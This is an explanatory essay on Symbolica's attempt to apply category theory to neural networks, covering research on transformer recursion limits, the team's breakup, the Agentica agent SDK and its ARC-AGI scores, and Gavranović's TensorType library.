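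He cited two papers. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained very small transformers to add 1 to a binary number, as in 1011 + 1 = 1100. With the digits in their usual order, the model learned the shortcut of finding the last 0, changing it to 1 and writing zeros after it. It always failed on numbers made only of ones, which have no 0 to find, and usually gave an answer one digit too short. On a harder task, listing the values in a tree from left to right, the models failed completely on trees they had not been trained on.

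In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on tasks made of simpler sub-tasks. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of matching words through a sequence and write down the neighbour of each. The model learned every sub-task, but the combination took roughly ten times as many examples as all the sub-tasks together. It succeeded with a million examples, so "fail" is too strong here, though the result supports Gavranović's point about data. Both groups found a weakness in transformers, but neither tested a network designed with category theory, so whether categorical deep learning would fix that weakness remained open.

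Andrew Dudzik, one of the DeepMind co-authors, made the stronger claim that "language models cannot do addition" in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025). A model can guess from the look of 8888 + 1112 that the answer is 10000. If one 8 becomes a 7, as in 8788 + 1112, the carrying stops partway and the answer is 9900, but Dudzik said models often still answer with a one and a row of zeros. Dudzik thought calling a calculator for every small step would be inefficient, and co-author Petar Veličković added that the model must still give the calculator the right numbers. Taco Cohen, another guest, partly disagreed, and thought a language model can learn the procedure but sometimes make mistakes, as a person does.

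Tests of 2025 models supported Dudzik's point. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew. Many of the errors were wrong carries next to a column that adds up to 9 or 10, much as in Dudzik's example. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code.

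Newer models have made the claim mostly outdated. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right. The hardest problem, which no model had solved in May 2025, was to multiply two nine-digit numbers.

Language models still make mistakes with recursion on other tasks. Counting is a simple fold that adds 1 for each item, yet in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash often miscounted long lists by exactly 100, such as answering 197 for 297. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs in Datalog, a query language whose rules can refer to themselves. Six models got 23.5% to 51.3% of the recursive tasks right, compared with 67.8% to 85.1% of the non-recursive ones. They usually wrote a recursive program where one was needed but often got the details wrong.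 In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026), larger models were not consistently better at following deeply nested instructions, which fits Gavranović's doubts about scale.

But a remedy does not have to involve a new architecture. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) trained an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters to call itself on smaller parts of a problem. The model then solved 98% of easy and 95% of medium logic puzzles, far more than the other methods tested. This is probably the best evidence against Gavranović's argument, because the puzzles require recursion and the transformer stayed the same.

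### Interpretability and safety

Gavranović and Lessard also expected their models to be interpretable and verifiable. In his talk, Gavranović called GPT-4 "completely inscrutable" and set the goal of building networks whose reasoning people can check. In the position paper, he and his co-authors hope that designers will eventually be able to specify which kinds of argument a network may use. Their nearest example is code, where they suggest that the right algebras could restrict a network to learning well-typed functions, whose inputs and outputs are always of the declared kind.

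Part of this is sound, because the layer with weights a, b and c is equivariant whatever values training gives them, so one proof covers every trained version. But the guarantee covers only the property the designer built in. For example, a program that returns its input list unchanged has the right type for a sorting program, since it takes a list and returns a list, but it doesn't sort. Interpretability is even harder to guarantee. A fold fixes the order in which a network combines the items, but a cell with a billion weights is no easier to understand than any other network of that size.

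CyberCat Institute took the idea further and proposed architectures that would provably act on preferences the designer chose, whatever the system learned. The proposal had no funding, and the institute itself pointed out a serious limit. An agent acts on its own picture of the world, so its behaviour is only as safe as that picture is accurate.

In 2024, people worried about the risks of AI asked whether Symbolica's work would make AI safer or mainly more capable. Greater capability seems easier to achieve. The company wanted its models to write code and prove theorems, and a network that learned recursion from fewer examples would be better at both, even if nobody could verify anything about it. To make AI safer, someone would also have to find a property worth guaranteeing, express it as algebra and build a model that performs well enough for people to choose it over an ordinary one.

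## How did the team break up, and what did each side do next?

According to Baez, Morgan had fired some of the category theorists by February 2025, and another had resigned. In December 2025 Symbolica released software for building AI agents, which runs on other firms' language models and contains little category theory. Gavranović and Ghani kept working on the mathematics, mainly on ways to handle tree-shaped data.

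### The dispute with Morgan

In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez told the story to warn colleagues that once their idea has helped someone raise a lot of money, that person may be able to fire them. He wrote that Morgan was "never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After a long series of disagreements, Morgan fired some of the mathematicians and had one of them removed from the office on the spot. Another mathematician left voluntarily.

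This account is second-hand and comes only from Baez. He counts many of the category theorists working in AI as friends, so he probably heard the mathematicians' side. He wrote that the people involved no longer talk about it publicly because of nondisclosure agreements. About twelve hours before publishing, he posted a draft on an online forum for category theorists. People who replied suggested other organisations for his list, but nobody disputed or confirmed what he said about Symbolica. The lack of objections is weak support, since the people who knew most could not comment. Neither Morgan nor the company seems to have given a public account, and they may well have had reasons that Baez never heard.

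His account also seems to conflict with Gavranović and Lessard's April 2024 statement that hypergraph rewriting had turned out to be unviable. Both accounts could be right if Morgan never accepted that conclusion, or thought that only one version of the idea had failed.

Baez did not name the people who were fired, and the known dates don't show who they were. Verity's post as director of research ended in August 2024, but it was interim, so its end is not evidence that Verity was fired. Lessard stayed until October 2025, eight months after Baez's article, so the group did not all leave at the same time.

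### Where the researchers went

Lessard is now a research fellow at Monash University, working with Susan Wei, and a senior mathematician at Sirius Beta. Lessard's interests include automated theorem proving, which was one of Symbolica's two original targets, and using algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory to study deep learning. Wilmes is at GitHub.

Gavranović is at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), a non-profit that applies category theory to checking AI systems. Baez listed Ghani there too in February 2025. Later that year, Ghani listed Kodamai, also in Glasgow, as an affiliation on a paper.

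GLAIVE has funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses proofs and mathematical models of the world to limit the risks from other AI agents. Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs lead GLAIVE's project, which is to design a type theory in which programmers can write functors and other categorical constructions directly. Gavranović and Lessard had hoped that verification would follow from Symbolica's new architectures, whereas at GLAIVE it is the main goal.

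### Agents that act by writing code

Symbolica released the Agentica SDK, a software kit for programmers, on 9 December 2025. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a database, and uses the results to choose the next one. Usually, the model picks an action from a fixed list and gets the result as text. An Agentica agent instead writes Python code, which runs in a session that stays open and keeps its results in memory.

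One example in Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* gives an agent access to a data service and asks how much the user has spent this month. Suppose the account has 4,000 transactions. The agent can write one line of code that fetches them all and stores them in a variable, and a second that adds up this month's. The model then reads only the total. If the transactions came back as text, the model would have to read them first, which costs money and makes mistakes more likely. The programmer also specifies that the answer must be a number, and Agentica enforces this.

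An agent can decide to start further agents and pass them objects from its own session. Each new agent gets only the data it needs, so no single model has to keep track of everything.

Agentica works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and its code is open source. On its own platform, Symbolica charges 5% on top of the cost of running the models. In March 2026 it added a version that lets people who don't program describe a task in plain English. Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) suggests uses such as watching for flats to rent in San Francisco and finding designer sales in London. Under Morgan's 2024 plan, customers would instead have trained small specialised models on architectures that Symbolica supplied.

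### Puzzles and games

Symbolica tested Agentica on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the researcher François Chollet started in 2019 to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An Agentica agent writes its guess as a Python function, runs it on the examples and revises it if the output is wrong.

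Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) compares three models with and without Agentica on the 120 public puzzles:

| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost per puzzle with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

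The gain was largest for the weakest model, but in each row Agentica removed between a quarter and a third of the failures. The GPT-5.2 comparison is approximate because the score for GPT-5.2 alone covers only 107 of the puzzles. It solved 64, which would be 53.33% if the 13 missing puzzles counted as failures.

It's less clear why the scores rose. Agentica cost more in every case, up to 7.6 times as much, and a model alone might also score higher if the same amount were spent on extra attempts. Running code probably accounts for more of the gain than the additional agents do. With GPT-5.2, another team had scored 68.33%, only two points below Agentica, using a similar Python session in which the model could not start other agents.

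The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of it when it launched on 25 March 2026, while the leading AI models scored 0.26%.

The same day, Symbolica published a score of 36.08% on the 25 public games, which it described as unverified, for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (Symbolica, 2026) reports that the agent finished seven games and passed 113 of the 182 levels, at a cost of $1,005. The score is lower than the share of levels passed (62%) because the benchmark gives less credit to solutions that take more actions than people need. Opus 4.6 alone had scored 0.25%, at a cost of $8,900.

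### Did the harness do the work?

The obvious objection is that a high score may reflect a programmer's intelligence instead of the model's if the programmer knows the games and writes the harness. The harness is the program around a model that determines what it sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, therefore kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

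One critic pointed out that Symbolica's published code for ARC-AGI-3 contained a lot of information about the challenge. The company said the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. It had made a similar argument about ARC-AGI-2 in February, writing that its strategy should in theory work for any complex reasoning task.

The company is right about the framework, which can also track rental listings. But Symbolica got its score with an agent written for these games and tested on the public ones. A test on hidden games would show how much the information in the code helped. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, later ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every user can switch on. The Agentica framework would probably meet that standard, but the ARC-AGI-3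 agent built with it probably would not.

Others have since beaten both results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, includes a system that reached 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. Another reached 99.0% for $400 by writing a Python model of each game and planning with it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of this year's contest scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

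OpenAI's models have also solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 without a harness made for the games. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games outside the public set when it could carry forward only its own written notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's system for preserving the model's reasoning between requests, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% in the same kind of setup. These results support one idea behind Agentica, that an agent does better if it doesn't have to reconstruct its work at every step. They are less encouraging for Symbolica's business, because OpenAI now provides much of that benefit itself.

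### How much category theory is in Agentica?

Symbolica's *Intelligence, Redefined* describes Agentica as "leveraging types and composition, two of the fundamental building blocks of category theory". The types are the declared kinds of input and output, such as "a number" or "a table of users". Composition means that one agent's result can be another's input.

Category theorists study both of these, but anyone who writes ordinary programs in a typed language works with them too. The published descriptions of Agentica do not mention monads, algebras or lenses, and a programmer who had never heard of category theory could have designed it.

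Agentica also uses types in a more limited way than Gavranović and Lessard had proposed. They wanted to build types into the network. Agentica's network is an ordinary language model, and Symbolica's documentation describes the types as runtime contracts. The contracts check only a value's type, so a wrong number still passes.

Symbolica says it is still working on something more ambitious, a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for writing provably correct programs. Its *Neural + Symbolic* says that the problem is unsolved and that "success is not guaranteed", and presents Agentica as a first step. Yet *Intelligence, Redefined* describes the company's category-theoretic architectures in the present tense, as if they already gave provable guarantees about a model's behaviour. Symbolica doesn't appear to have published any test of such an architecture. It's also hard to see how Agentica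 is a step towards one, because Agentica depends on LLMs, which the architecture is supposed to replace.

A computer algebra system also called Symbolica recently added symbolic integration, which calculates integrals as exact formulas. The system seems to be unrelated to the company.

### TensorType and arrays of trees

Gavranović's main project since leaving is TensorType, a library for writing neural networks in the programming language Idris 2. He presents it in an abstract for the 2026 Applied Category Theory conference. Researchers increasingly want networks to process proofs and algebraic expressions, which are structured as trees. Standard software expects rectangular arrays, so they first flatten each tree into a sequence. A tree with 5 on its left branch and a fork to 7 and 9 on its right might become "(5 (7 9))". The network then has to learn from examples which brackets belong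 together, even though the programmer already knew.

*TensorType* (Gavranović, 2026) avoids the flattening by using containers, which Ghani helped to develop and which describe data types by shapes and positions. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, describes a table with two rows and three columns by the list (2, 3). TensorType replaces each number in this list with a container. The container for rows of length 3 has a single shape with three positions.

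Two containers C and D combine into a new one, C ▷ D, as follows:

- To choose a shape, choose a shape of C and then, for each position in it, a shape of D.
- To choose a position, choose a position in the shape of C and then a position in the shape of D found there.

If C is "rows of length 2" and D is "rows of length 3", the only possible shape is an ordinary table with 2 × 3 = 6 positions. If D is instead "binary trees", each of C's two positions holds its own tree, and the trees can differ. If numbers appear only at the tips, a tree with three tips and a tree with two give 3 + 2 = 5 positions.

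For a longer list, TensorType combines the containers with a fold, the same right-to-left procedure that the position paper used for lists:

Tensor [C, D, E] = C ▷ (D ▷ (E ▷ Scalar))

Here Scalar is the container with one shape and one position, which holds a single number. This definition covers all ordinary arrays and arrays of trees.

An index into a tree is a path. In the example above, "right, left" leads to 7, while "left, left" leads nowhere because the left branch ends at 5. Idris allows types to depend on values, so the type of an index can depend on the tree. If a program uses "left, left" on this tree, the compiler rejects it before it runs. In Python, the same mistake would usually appear only when the program reached that line, perhaps hours into training. If a tree arrives while the Idris program is running, the programmer must write code that establishes that the path exists.

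Reshaping an array is a kind of lens. To turn the two-by-three table into a row of six, the forward part of the lens gives the new shape, and the backward part finds where in the table the number for each position in the row is stored. Counting from 0, position 4 in the row comes from row 1, column 1 of the table. None of the numbers move, so reshaping takes the same time for a large array as for a small one. NumPy and PyTorch do this with separate bookkeeping, which TensorType doesn't need.

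Some operations depend on a regular shape. Swapping the rows and columns of a table works because every row has the same length, so it doesn't work for a row of differently shaped trees. The dot product is more flexible and works for two trees of the same shape, by multiplying the numbers at matching positions and adding the results.

Ghani has worked on the same connection. In *Containers* (2025), Ghani, Hyvernat and Šinkarovs argue that type theorists have said little about tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. They propose containers as the remedy because containers are easy to combine.

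TensorType is at a very early stage. According to its repository, its main purpose for now is to let researchers try out structured networks quickly. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, and TensorType can already express a general form of it for trees as well as sequences. Gavranović's abstract reports no trained network, so it is not yet known whether a model given a proof as a tree learns more from it than a transformer given the same proof as text.
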